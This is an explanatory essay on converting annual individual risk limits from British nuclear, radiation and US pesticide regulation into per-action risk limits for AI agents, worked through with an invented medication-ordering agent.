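# Converting annual individual risk limits into limits on the single actions of AI agents

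## What an annual individual risk limit says

Annual individual risk is the probability that a stated source, or set of sources, will kill a given person within one year. Regulators of nuclear power, chemicals and other dangerous industries set limits on it. In Britain the limit for a member of the public is 1 in 10,000. Running a plant that exposes a neighbour to a higher risk ordinarily can't be justified.

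Such a limit fits a plant fairly well. The plant stays where it is, and before it opens, engineers can list most of the ways it might fail, estimate how likely each one is, and compare the total with the limit. The limit is harder to apply to an AI agent, which is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by choosing its own next step and carrying it out through other software. The agent makes these choices one at a time, thousands of times a year, and a yearly limit doesn't specify how much risk its maker should allow in the next one.

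An action is a step an agent takes that changes something outside the agent, such as sending an instruction to a pharmacy. Reading a patient's file or reasoning about it is not an action. A copy is one of multiple running instances of an agent that all use the same model.

In an invented example, a health service gives each of 1 million patients a copy of a medication agent, which orders repeat prescriptions, adjusts doses within a doctor's plan and tells the patient what to take and when. Each copy takes 20 actions a day, or 7,300 a year. The part of one person's risk limit that goes to one system is called its source share. The regulator sets the medication agent's source share at 1 in 100,000 per patient per year.

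### Harm, person, source and period

A risk figure has a definite meaning only if it specifies what might happen, to whom, from what source, and over what period. The standard British account is *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992), by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator of workplace safety. Its strict definition of risk is the probability that "a specified undesirable event will occur in a specified period".

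The British limits apply to the risk of death. HSE admits that this is a simplification. For example, except in very large doses, radiation raises the chance of a cancer decades later rather than killing at once. HSE put the typical loss at about 15 years of life for such a death, against about 35 for a death in an accident, and noted that a radiation death could therefore count as 15/35, or 0.43, of an accidental one. The limits don't make this adjustment, so a fatal overdose caused by the medication agent counts as one death whether the patient was 25 or 85.

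The meaning of an individual risk figure depends on which people it covers. HSE gives the example of hang-gliding, where a national average risk of 1 in 20 million is meaningless because almost nobody in the nation hang-glides. The same problem arose when Michael Barnes QC, who led the public inquiry into a new nuclear station at Hinkley Point, suggested limiting the average risk to a plant's workers to 1 in 5,000. HSE declined to make this a standard of tolerability. An operator can lower an average by counting more people who face little danger, such as temporary staff or employees who never go near radiation.

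An average would be just as misleading for the medication agent. Suppose 10,000 frail patients each faced a risk of 1 in 2,000 a year and the other 990,000 patients faced none. The average risk would be 1 in 200,000, half the source share, but each frail patient's risk would be fifty times the share.

Regulators therefore often calculate the risk to a hypothetical person who represents those most exposed. Around a plant, this is someone at a particular spot. In its accident estimates for nuclear stations, HSE assumed that this person never leaves that spot, which overstates the risk to real neighbours, who go to work and on holiday. For the medication agent, the risk depends on the patient's health and drugs rather than location, so the hypothetical person would have to be, for example, a patient with failing kidneys who is prescribed a drug whose safe and dangerous doses are close together.

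The limit also needs to specify the source of the risk, since a limit on one plant differs from a limit on all plants together. The analyst adds up the chances of harm from every significant cause of failure at that source, including human error. For the medication agent, the sum would include wrong doses, duplicate orders and instructions sent for the wrong patient.

Finally, the limit's period of a year is a convention, and other industries use other units. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point out that aviation sets its limits per flight-hour. American rules allow a catastrophic failure no more than once in a billion flight-hours, which is roughly 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Because that limit applies to the aircraft, a passenger's yearly risk depends on how many hours they spend on board. An annual individual limit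 applies to a person and covers all the risk they face from the source during the year, however unevenly it is spread. Small yearly risks also add up over a lifetime. Someone who lived for 70 years with a yearly risk of exactly 1 in 10,000 would have about a 0.7% chance of dying from that source.

### How Britain arrived at its figures

The British scheme has three bands. A risk above the tolerability limit is unacceptable in any ordinary circumstances. If a risk is below the broadly acceptable level, the regulator, HSE, seeks no further reduction. Risks in the wide band between these levels are tolerable, meaning that people put up with them for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that somebody is keeping them under control and will reduce them further where possible. HSE stresses that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable".

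The figures date from the planning inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear station. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran it, recommended in 1986 that HSE publish tolerable levels of risk so that the public and Parliament could argue about them. HSE began with the risks that workers already accepted. It found that the highest risk any substantial group in British industry ordinarily accepted was about 1 in 1,000 a year, which was typical of the riskier jobs in offshore oil, at the coal face or on roofs. Only fishermen and some small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced higher risks. HSE therefore made 1 in 1,000 a year the tolerability limit for workers.

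For the public, HSE judged that the limit should be at least ten times stricter, which gave 1 in 10,000 a year. People accept far less risk when others impose it than when they choose it, and people who live near a plant don't earn wages from it as its workers do. The factor of ten is a round number, but HSE supported the resulting limit by noting that it was about the average yearly risk of dying in a traffic accident.

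HSE based the broadly acceptable level, 1 in a million a year, on the risks people ignore. It is roughly the yearly chance of being electrocuted at home. HSE reasoned that a risk of this size does not lead anyone to change their ordinary behaviour, so long as there is some benefit and proper precautions are in place. A British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within the year. Adding 1 in 10,000, the other figure for the public, would raise that chance by about 11%, while adding 1 in a million would raise it by about 0.1%.

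Barnes proposed tightening the limit to 1 in 100,000 for the public near a plant such as Hinkley Point. HSE kept 1 in 10,000 as the maximum for any large industrial plant, but adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, reasoning that a new station could broadly achieve it. The medication agent's share also happens to be 1 in 100,000.

This derivation infers what risks people tolerate from the risks they have put up with, but a miner who needs the job may not have agreed to the risk in any strong sense. The method was common, though. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) recounts that Chauncey Starr, an American nuclear engineer and a pioneer of risk analysis, reached the same upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 per person per year from the risks of routine living. Many later regulators seem to have skipped this reasoning. Koessler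 and colleagues found that most had apparently copied thresholds from other industries or countries, which may be why 1 in a million is so common. HSE itself never claimed that one set of limits suits every hazard, and it left the final judgement to Parliament and the public. Anyone who applies these figures to AI agents therefore needs to argue that the benefits and the consent are comparable.

*Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft from Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), keeps all the numbers and gives the two boundaries its own names.

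| Boundary | Workers, per year | Public, per year | ONR's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerability limit | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Basic safety level |
| Broadly acceptable level | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Regulatory focus level |

For death from radiation accidents, the draft applies the stricter pair, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, to both workers and the public.

An old installation whose risk is above the basic safety level may keep running for a time if its operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, ONR would consider shutting it down. The regulatory focus level marks where inspectors should stop putting in effort, and ONR warns against treating it as a target. The whole framework guides inspectors' attention and, in ONR's words, "has no legal status", so operators' legal duty is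 separate from it.

### The duty below the limit

That duty comes from the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 and requires an operator to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). In practice, the operator must adopt any further precaution unless its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This test is stricter than an ordinary cost-benefit test, which would require precautions only up to the point where costs equal benefits, and it becomes stricter as the risk approaches the tolerability limit.

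How far the comparison of cost and benefit should favour safety is less settled. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, written for inspectors of major chemical sites and since withdrawn, valued preventing one death at about £1.65 million in 2008 prices. It said that in the middle band an operator must be willing to accept a ratio of cost to benefit of at least 1. It mentioned 10 as a suggested maximum, but acknowledged that nobody had worked out how the ratio should rise from 1 to 10.

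The medication agent's annual risk of 1 in 100,000 lies in the middle band. If an extra check by a pharmacist halved the risk to every patient, it would prevent five expected deaths a year across 1 million patients, a benefit worth £8.25 million. The operator could refuse the check only if it cost more than £8.25 million a year at a ratio of 1, or £82.5 million at a ratio of 10. These thresholds rise in proportion to the number of patients, which doesn't affect the individual limit.

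An operator therefore may not treat the limit as an allowance to use up. HSE says the law requires employers to do better than the just-tolerable level and "not just to stick" there. If the medication agent ran at a risk of exactly 1 in 100,000 and its operator could have cut that to 1 in 500,000 for a trivial sum, the operator would have failed in its duty even though it never exceeded its share.

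An individual limit also does not cap the total number of deaths. Group risk, which regulators usually call societal risk, is the risk to a whole population, expressed as expected deaths per year or as the frequency of accidents that kill at least a given number. A plant may keep the risk to every neighbour at 1 in a million and still have some chance of killing thousands in a single accident. A source share of 1 in 100,000 permits ten expected deaths a year among a million patients but one among a hundred thousand. Regulators therefore set separate limits for groups. ONR's draft sets the basic safety level for an accident that kills 100 people or more at 1 in 100,000 a year for a whole site, ten times stricter than its limit for the death of one person.

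### Numbers proposed for AI

No regulator appears to have set an annual individual risk limit for AI agents. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) provides the most direct evidence. It compared the main AI rules in the European Union, China and the United States and found that no major framework states in measurable terms what level of risk is acceptable. The comparison covered rules written for AI. A limit on a chemical plant would presumably still bind the plant's operator if an agent ran the valves, because the limit covers every cause of failure.

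AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead. A capability threshold names something a model can do, such as giving real help to a person building a biological weapon, and requires extra safeguards once a model can do it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) observes that this captures the possibility of harm but often leaves out how likely it is. The wording also tends to be loose. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the safety policies of twelve companies against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" with no measurable condition attached. In September 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) made the same complaint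 about "meaningful uplift", a common phrase in thresholds for biological weapons, calling it too vague to enforce consistently.

In 2024 Koessler and colleagues argued that a risk threshold, a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm, is more principled than a capability threshold because it refers to the harm itself. It also stops a company from deciding after the event that whatever risk it took was acceptable. But they objected to relying on risk thresholds because estimates of AI risk were too unreliable and a firm limit would tempt companies to produce low estimates. They advised companies to use risk thresholds mainly to help set capability thresholds, and they recommended no figure. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also offered guidance on setting thresholds without giving definitive likelihoods.

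Figures do appear in a few places, but they don't meet all four parts of the definition of an annual individual limit. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of tolerating no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This specifies a source, a period and a harm, but not the person at risk. In a worked example in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a system with a risk score of 0.18 passes a threshold of 0.25, but a score of this kind doesn't correspond to a probability of death.

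Levy and Perl's proposal is the closest to the engineering tradition. They want a public authority to set an acceptable failure probability and the range of conditions in which the system will operate. A statistical test then computes an upper bound on the system's true failure rate, without access to its inner workings. Their test measures how often small random changes to an input make a neural network misclassify it. To convert this rate into an annual individual risk, we would also need to know how many inputs concern a given person in a year and how often a misclassification kills.

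Campos and colleagues also describe a risk tolerance as a "budget" that developers may spend, up to the limit, on one capability or another. The metaphor is useful for dividing a limit among several uses, but it fits poorly with ALARP, under which nobody is entitled to use up the remainder. The two are compatible only if the budget sets the maximum risk for each use and the duty to reduce risk still applies below that maximum.

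*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) presents ALARP as a way to avoid the conclusion that an advanced AI system's potential harm looks infinitely severe if it has even a negligible chance of causing human extinction. ALARP probably doesn't help there. If the harm is infinite, no finite cost is disproportionate to preventing it, so the duty to spend has no limit. ALARP works for the medication agent because each death is a finite harm with a conventional monetary value.

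Koessler and colleagues think regulators are the most legitimate choice to set the limit. Campos and colleagues agree, but would have companies state their own tolerances until regulators act. Khlaaf and Myers West are much more critical of the interim, arguing that AI companies and safety organisations have already taken over a decision that belongs to democratic bodies. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) has done some groundwork for a common standard. It brought together experts from government, industry, universities and civil society to work towards shared risk tiers for advanced AI, and concluded that a complete standard would need further work.

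### Harms other than death

Most of the things that could go wrong with the medication agent would not kill anyone. A patient might spend a week in hospital, pay for drugs twice, or find that an employer has received a list of their prescriptions. The British limits do not cover these harms. HSE was aware of this gap and cited the 1976 release of dioxins at Seveso in Italy, which is not known to have killed anyone but may have damaged the health of many people.

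Injury is the easiest to add. A regulator would define an event that doctors can recognise, such as a hospital admission for an overdose, and give it its own yearly limit, looser than the one for death. This has a precedent in the HSE guidance, which mentions that planners use the risk of a "dangerous dose" instead of the risk of death when they decide what can be built near chemical sites.

Financial losses need a different sort of limit because they vary in size and an operator can repay them. The limit could cap either the yearly probability of a loss above a stated sum or the expected loss. The choice matters because a small overcharge every month and the rare emptying of a bank account can have the same expected value.

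Privacy is the hardest of the three. HSE could derive its limits because it had records of how many miners and roofers died each year and could argue that people tolerated those rates. A privacy regulator would first have to decide what counts as one breach, then find out how often people suffer one now and whether they knowingly tolerate it. Koessler and colleagues make a similar point about discrimination and disinformation, which need suitable ways of measuring harm before anyone can set a threshold.

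Separate limits for each harm would not settle how to compare those harms. HSE suggested a table listing each possible outcome with its probability, and a weighted total if anyone wanted one. It preferred that the total not replace the table, because the weights are value judgements and a single figure hides them. For the medication agent, the weights would have to set how many hospital admissions, or how many leaked prescription lists, count as much as one death.

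## Sharing one person's limit among several systems

The medication agent's source share is 1 in 100,000 a year, a tenth of Britain's limit for a member of the public. Whether a regulator needs to divide the limit depends on what it covers, and the cited sources disagree about that.

HSE set 1 in 10,000 as the highest risk that anyone should bear "from any single large scale hazardous plant". Someone living between two such plants could therefore face a risk of 2 in 10,000 without either operator exceeding the limit. *The 2007 Recommendations of the International Commission on Radiological Protection* instead apply the yearly dose limit to a person's total dose from "all regulated sources". The Commission (ICRP) is an independent body whose advice most national radiation rules follow. Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018), in *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*,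 go further by defining individual risk as the sum of the risks from every hazard a person meets, at work and at home. They read the British limits as maximums for that sum.

If a patient deals with 30 AI systems and the limit of 1 in 10,000 applies to each, the patient's total risk may reach 3 in 1,000, three times the limit for workers. If the limit applies to all the AI systems together, the total stays at 1 in 10,000, and somebody has to divide it among them. If it applies to every hazard in the patient's life, nothing is left for the AI systems, because the average risk of dying in traffic is already about 1 in 10,000. Nobody could enforce a limit on every hazard, and Stanley and colleagues allow only for other accidents on the same site when they set targets.

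HSE's version was safer in practice than it looks because few people live beside more than one or two large plants, and HSE expected ALARP to keep most plants well below the maximum. It estimated that most people near a modern nuclear station faced a risk of about 1 in a million a year. AI agents, however, take up no land, so nothing physical restricts how many can affect one patient, and nobody has records showing that the risk from each is usually a hundredth of the limit. A limit on AI agents should therefore probably apply to a person's total risk from all the AI systems that could kill them.

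### Radiation: a limit for the person, a constraint for each source

The radiation limit for a member of the public is 1 millisievert (mSv) a year, a unit of dose weighted by the harm it does to the body. ICRP estimates the risk of fatal cancer at roughly 5% per sievert (1,000 mSv), so 1 mSv carries about a 1 in 20,000 chance of an eventual death. That risk is half of what HSE allows from a single plant, yet the limit applies to the total dose from all regulated sources, excluding natural background radiation and patients' own medical treatment.

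Cooper, Bouffler and colleagues (2009), in *Application of the 2007 Recommendations of the ICRP to the UK*, explain how British regulators keep a person's total dose below the limit. The regulators give each new source a dose constraint, a ceiling that applies while the source is being designed. The highest constraint for a single new source is 0.3 mSv a year, which carries a risk of about 1.5 in 100,000. Designers reject any option that would exceed the constraint, then reduce the dose further as far as is reasonable. They calculate the dose, as HSE does, for a hypothetical person among the most exposed. The limit applies to this person's total dose from regulated sources, in which Cooper and colleagues include the dose from radioactivity that past authorised releases left in the environment.

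A constraint is softer than a limit. If a working plant exceeds its constraint, the regulator looks into the reasons but need not take action, because the limit still applies. Even if every source meets its constraint, a person's total dose can exceed the limit. Three sources at 0.3 mSv each give a person 0.9 mSv, and a fourth brings the total to 1.2 mSv, above the 1 mSv limit. One respondent in ONR's *SAPs 2014*, a table of comments on its safety principles, raised this problem for neighbouring nuclear sites and proposed giving each a constraint that would keep the total below 1 mSv.

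*Implementation of the dose limit for members of the public* (German Commission on Radiological Protection, 2015) doubted that constraints could guarantee the limit, because nobody knows in advance how many sources will affect a given person and an operator can control only its own source. The Commission recommended adding up the doses directly at the place where the total is highest. To simplify the sum, analysts could leave out minor sources, such as a group that together made up less than 10% of the total. Germany could do without fixed shares because the doses were so small. Even at the most exposed places, nuclear sites contributed under 1% of the limit.

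Both of the Commission's objections are stronger for AI agents. A new power station takes years to build and its neighbours know about it, whereas a patient can install another agent in a minute without telling the health service.

Any such scheme also depends on what counts as one source. ICRP warns against splitting sources to avoid action or combining them to exaggerate the need for it. The British definition treats a group of facilities as one source if their operator can optimise them as a whole. Under a similar rule, the medication agent's developer couldn't claim three shares of the limit by registering prescription orders, dose changes and patient advice as separate systems, because one team designs and improves them together.

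### Chemical plants: dividing by ten

Engineers at chemical plants face the same problem within a single site. They often study one accident scenario at a time, such as a tank overflowing, with a method called layer of protection analysis. They estimate how often the triggering event occurs, multiply by the chance that each safeguard fails, and compare the result with a target. The target has to be low enough to allow for the other accidents that could kill the same worker.

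According to Stanley and colleagues, the usual solution is to make the target ten times stricter, on the assumption that a site might have about ten similar major accidents that could affect one person. Their worked example divides the workers' limit of 1 in 1,000 by ten, giving 1 in 10,000. They then aim for the middle of the tolerable band instead of its top. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million is 1 in 100,000. This second step builds in some of the reduction that ALARP would probably require anyway and is unrelated to sharing.

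Stanley and colleagues call the factor of ten "very generic" and expect it to be wrong for many sites. They still think it is a fair approximation, because risk assessments are themselves inaccurate and usually err on the side of caution.

*Allocation of Risk Tolerance Criteria*, a technical note from the process-safety consultancy Primatech, replaces the assumed ten with a count of scenarios. The analyst divides the limit for the whole facility by the largest number of scenarios that could kill any one person. In Primatech's example, 1,000 scenarios could kill somebody on the site but no more than 100 could kill the same person, so the analyst divides by 100. The count must include accidents that start elsewhere in the plant and accidents that kill several people at once.

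For AI agents, the equivalent number is how many systems could kill one particular patient, which is far smaller than the number on the market. The number of patients doesn't matter. Stanley and colleagues say it is a common mistake to believe that an individual limit must become stricter when an accident could affect more people.

### Food and water: adding up the routes

Before 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) typically judged a pesticide by its residues in food. The Food Quality Protection Act of that year required it to consider "aggregate exposure", meaning exposure to one chemical by several pathways. The EPA now counts exposure from food, drinking water and use around the home, whether the person swallows the chemical, breathes it in or absorbs it through the skin.

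EPA compared the total to a cup. Rawlins and Stolte explained the idea to farmers on behalf of the American Farm Bureau Federation in *Farmers, Consumers Ask, 'Does The Risk Cup Runneth Over?'*. A full cup is the amount a person could take in every day for 70 years without significant risk. Regulators calculate it by dividing the highest dose that has no effect on laboratory animals by 100. In Rawlins and Stolte's example, this gives 100 parts per million. If 20 crops may each carry 5 parts per million, the cup is full and EPA can't approve the pesticide for anything else.

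The law took effect before EPA had data on most of the other routes, so EPA reserved parts of the cup by default: 10% for drinking water, 5% for indoor use and 5% for outdoor use. EPA describes the 10% for water as an interim assumption it used while developing better methods. Rawlins and Stolte told farmers to gather data, because real measurements were almost always lower than the defaults, which left room for more uses. The insecticide Lorsban, with more than 400 uses, looked likely to lose some of them until data showed that farmers never treated every acre at the maximum rate. The Farm Bureau had an interest in that conclusion, but the defaults create a good incentive because a company that wants more room has to measure exposure.

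Regulators also set limits for chemicals in drinking water by allotting tap water a fraction of a person's permitted daily dose. Howd, Brown and Fan (2004) describe this fraction, called the "relative source contribution", in *Risk Assessment for Chemicals in Drinking Water*. Regulators multiply the permitted daily dose per kilogram by body weight and by this fraction, then divide by the litres a person drinks in a day to get the highest concentration they will accept in the water.

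EPA's guidance sets the fraction at 20% when data are poor. It allows 50% when there are some data but no sign of other significant sources, and at most 80% when regulators expect no other source. Howd and colleagues, who worked for California's environmental agency, complained that regulators overused the 20% default and that it rested on "tradition, not data". *An Analysis of the Use of the Relative Source Contribution Term* (Durda, 2022) describes federal and state regulators as still using the fraction.

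EPA also permits subtraction, in which regulators estimate people's exposure from other sources and allot the rest of the limit to water. If a patient's other AI systems posed a combined risk of 4 in 100,000, subtraction would give the medication agent the remaining 6 in 100,000 and leave nothing for any system added later. A fixed fraction would give the agent less but leave part of the limit available for later systems.

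The comparison with chemicals is imperfect, because regulators use the fraction only for chemicals that they presume to be harmless below some threshold. They don't use it for most carcinogens, where they presume that any dose adds some risk. The risk from an AI agent is more like a carcinogen's. The limit of 1 in 10,000 is a risk that a regulator has chosen to tolerate, and a patient whose risk is well below it can still die.

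Chemicals can also combine in the body. Consumer Reports (2013) notes that under the 1996 law, pesticides with the same toxic mechanism must meet the safety standard as a group. The effects of AI systems can combine in a similar way. The medication agent might raise a patient's dose of a sedative, within the doctor's plan, in the same week that another company's sleep app recommends an over-the-counter sleeping pill. Either might be safe alone. If each company estimates only the risk from its own system, neither estimate, nor their sum, will include the risk of a death caused by the combination.

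### Thirty systems with a tenth each

Dividing the limit of 1 in 10,000 by the factor of ten gives the medication agent a share of 1 in 100,000. This is slightly stricter than the British constraint on a new radiation source. A patient stays within the limit if no more than ten systems have a share of this size.

Now suppose that the patient meets 30 of them. Besides the medication agent, there might be a system that controls an insulin pump, one that sorts emergency calls, a driverless taxi and a heating controller. If each runs at its full share, the patient's total is:

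30 × 1/100,000 = 3/10,000

This is three times the limit, yet every operator has kept to its share. (Adding the risks overstates the total very slightly, because a patient can die only once, but at this scale the error is far below 1%.)

| Systems that could kill one patient | Total if each has 1 in 100,000 | Equal share that keeps the total at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
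| 30 | 3 in 10,000 | 1 in 300,000 |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 200 | 2 in 1,000 | 1 in 2 million |

At 100 systems, the equal share falls to the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million. If 200 systems each carried a risk just under that level, a regulator could ignore every one of them even though the patient's total risk was almost twice the limit. The German rule that restricts how much of the total analysts may leave out would help prevent this.

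Most systems would presumably use less than their full shares, just as most crops carry less pesticide than the law allows. If the typical system used a tenth of its share, 30 systems would together add only 3 in 100,000 to a patient's annual risk. But a regulator would need measurements to rely on this, and the patients who encounter the most systems are probably also the sickest, for whom each system is more dangerous than average.

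### Who could allot the shares

Most proposals for AI risk budgets set a budget for a single company or system. Campos and colleagues describe a budget for a single developer. A developer that concentrates on coding might assign more of its budget to the risk of cyberattacks. *CENTRY* (2026) divides the budget of a single AI system among its data, hardware and model, and continually estimates how much each has used. Both methods could help the medication agent's developer stay within its share, but neither provides a way to decide how large that share should be when the patient also uses 29 other systems.

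*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) finds that AI companies set their thresholds in an ad hoc way, and proposes a common minimum standard with a shared way of measuring risk. It quotes the AI company Anthropic as acknowledging that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers. Dividing one person's limit among systems would require shared measurement, since nobody can add up risks that each company calculates differently. But a common standard doesn't cap the total risk, so the 30 systems above can all meet the same standard and together still put the patient over the limit.

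*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a coordinator, modelled on bank supervision, that is closer to an allotting authority. The coordinator would score each deployment by multiplying the computing power used to train the model by two factors between 0 and 1, one for its autonomy and one for its reach. It would recalculate the score whenever the reach changed, which would suit the medication agent because a link to a new pharmacy network could change how many systems affect each patient. But the score measures how much damage a model could do across society, not the probability of harm to a particular person, so the coordinator could use it to decide which systems to examine first but not to set their shares.

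Unlike these proposals, the pesticide scheme has a total for the person and a regulator that can refuse a new use once the total is reached. An equivalent for AI would probably need two levels. The government would divide a person's limit among sectors such as health, transport and the home, and each sector's regulator would divide its part among individual systems. A health regulator can find out which agents a patient meets through the health service, but it can't count the patient's taxi rides. However, any unused part of one sector's limit couldn't be used in another unless someone kept an account for each person.

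### Late entrants and unequal shares

If a regulator gives out shares of the limit in order of arrival and the first ten systems use it up, the eleventh gets nothing, even if it is safer than the others. Reserving part of the limit, as EPA did, only postpones the problem.

Radiation protection sets stricter limits for new sources than for existing ones. Cooper and colleagues advised a constraint below 0.15 mSv for new nuclear power stations, half the usual maximum, and left existing stations under their old arrangements. One reason they gave was that protection is easier to design into a new plant than to add to an old one. This reason is much weaker for software. A developer can often update an old agent for every patient overnight, so there is little reason to allow established systems a larger share of a person's limit.

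The regulator could instead divide the limit again whenever a system joins. If the shares are equal, an eleventh system would reduce each share only slightly, from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 110,000, but by the thirtieth, each system would have a third of what the first ten started with. Companies would object that they can't design for a limit that keeps changing, and some might have to withdraw agents that patients depend on. Shares that expire after a fixed number of years might be a reasonable compromise, since companies could plan for the expiry date.

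When a system shuts down, its share of the person's limit shouldn't become available to other systems at once. The medication agent could leave a wrong repeat prescription in a patient's record, and the pharmacy might go on filling it for months. The regulator could keep counting this risk until someone has checked the records, as Cooper and colleagues do with past radioactive releases.

Equal shares are simple, but they ignore how much each system benefits the patient. ICRP ties the constraint to benefit. It suggests 1 mSv or less where society benefits but the exposed person doesn't, and between 1 and 20 mSv where that person usually benefits, as with workers or people caring for a patient treated with radioactive drugs. On this principle, the medication agent should get a larger share than a drone that flies over the patient's house to deliver a neighbour's parcel. Campos and colleagues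 would also consider expected benefits, but they leave the judgement to the developer, and few developers will rate their own product as less useful than a competitor's. Someone else would have to decide, and they would need evidence of benefit to the people bearing the risk.

The same reasoning might exempt the medication agent from the scheme. Dose limits don't apply to patients' medical exposures, because ICRP considers that a limit could do more harm than good. Suppose human prescribing errors killed 3 in 100,000 patients a year and the agent would reduce this to 2 in 100,000. A strict share of the limit would prevent the agent from being used, and ten more people would die each year among a million patients.

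This is a serious objection, but the medical exemption requires someone to judge that each procedure will do the particular patient more good than harm. The medication agent doesn't meet this condition, because it takes 20 actions a day within a general plan and no doctor judges each one. A regulator could still give the agent a larger share if trials showed that it replaced a greater risk.

### When one action passes through several companies' systems

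Suppose the medication agent orders a drug, a second company's system at the pharmacy checks the order, and a third company's system arranges delivery. The risk that the order kills the patient should count once towards the patient's total. The total will be too high if all three companies count that risk in full, and too low if none of them counts it because each assumes another will.

The companies' risks also depend on each other. Suppose that without any check the agent's orders would kill 1 patient in 1,000 a year, and that the pharmacy's system stops 99 out of every 100 fatal orders. The remaining risk is 1 in 100,000, which equals the agent's share. Then the pharmacy's supplier releases an update, and the system now stops only 90 out of 100. The risk rises to 1 in 10,000, the whole public limit, although nobody has changed the medication agent and its operator might not hear about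 the update.

The older rules support treating such a chain as one source. ICRP says it is wrong to regard waste disposal as separate from the activity that produces the waste, and HSE says an operator can't subcontract responsibility for safety to consultants. The health service could likewise hold a single share for the whole route from prescription to patient. Its contracts would divide this share among the three companies and require each to give notice before changing anything that affects the error rate. The health service is better placed to do this than the agent's developer, because it chooses the pharmacy system and can disconnect it.

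The arrangement fails when no single organisation has chosen all the systems in the chain. For example, a patient's personal assistant, bought from an app store, might contact the pharmacy's system by itself. A regulator could then count the risk against the last company able to stop the order, in this case the pharmacy's supplier. That would at least give the supplier a reason to refuse orders from agents it knows nothing about.

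## From a yearly share to a probability per action

The medication agent needs a per-action limit to check its next action against a yearly share. This limit is the highest probability of killing a given person that a single action may have. The simplest way to set it is to divide the share equally among all the actions in a year that can affect that person.

Call the share L, the number of actions N and the per-action limit p. As far as the agent is concerned, a patient survives the year by surviving every action. If each action carries a risk of exactly p, the chance of surviving the first is 1 − p, the chance of surviving the first two is (1 − p)², and the chance of surviving all N is (1 − p)^N. The regulator wants that last chance to equal 1 − L, so:

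p = 1 − (1 − L)^(1/N)

When L is small, this is almost exactly L/N. For the medication agent:

1/100,000 ÷ 7,300 ≈ 1.4 in a billion

The exact formula gives a result only 1 part in 200,000 higher, so the rest of the arithmetic here uses simple division.

### Why the sum is a safe bound

This calculation doesn't assume that the actions are independent. It assumes that p is the risk of each action given that the patient has survived the earlier ones, and chances of that kind always multiply. If two successive actions carry different risks, p₁ and p₂, the chance of surviving both is:

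(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) = 1 − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂

The chance of dying is therefore p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂, which is never more than p₁ + p₂. The same step works for each further action. The yearly risk can't exceed the sum of the action risks, however the actions influence each other, so an operator that keeps the sum below 1 in 100,000 keeps to its share, even if some actions are riskier than others.

The bound depends on assessing each action in light of what the agent has already done. Suppose the medication agent raises a patient's dose of a blood thinner on Monday, and on Thursday orders a repeat prescription of a painkiller that makes bleeding more likely. Either action alone carries a risk of 1 in a billion, but together they carry a risk of 1 in 10,000. If the agent assesses them separately, the risks add up to only 2 in a billion and it takes both actions. When Monday's change is taken into account,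 Thursday's order carries a risk of 1 in 10,000, which is ten times the share for the whole year, so the agent should refuse it or ask a doctor.

### From fatal actions to wrong actions

Most of the medication agent's errors would do no lasting harm, so its developer needs to know how many errors the limit permits. An action's risk is the product of three chances:

p = w × s × k

Here w is the chance that the action is wrong, s is the chance that no safeguard stops a wrong action, and k is the chance that an unstopped wrong action kills the patient.

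Suppose there are no safeguards, so that s is 1, and that 1 wrong action in 1,000 kills a patient. The permitted rate of wrong actions is then 1 in 730,000, or about 1.4 in a million. At that rate, a single patient would experience one wrong action about every hundred years. Across a million patients, the agent takes 7.3 billion actions a year, of which 10,000 could be wrong and 10 fatal, matching the number of expected deaths that the share permits.

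The agent can make more errors if a safeguard catches some of them. When a safety system at a chemical plant relies on an operator to act, HSE typically assumes that the operator fails 1 time in 10. The lowest failure rate it accepts is 1 in 100, and only where the plant has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training. If a pharmacist checked every action and missed 1 error in 10, the agent could be wrong 1.4 times in 100,000. If the pharmacist missed only 1 in 100, the agent could take about one wrong action per patient per year.

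No pharmacist could check every action, though. A million patients generate 20 million actions a day, and at ten seconds each, checking them would take about 7,000 people working eight-hour shifts. No alarm would prompt the pharmacists either, so even 1 in 10 may be too optimistic. The errors they missed might also be deadlier than average. A pharmacist would probably spot a hundredfold overdose more easily than a plausible dose of the wrong drug, so k has to describe the errors that get past the check.

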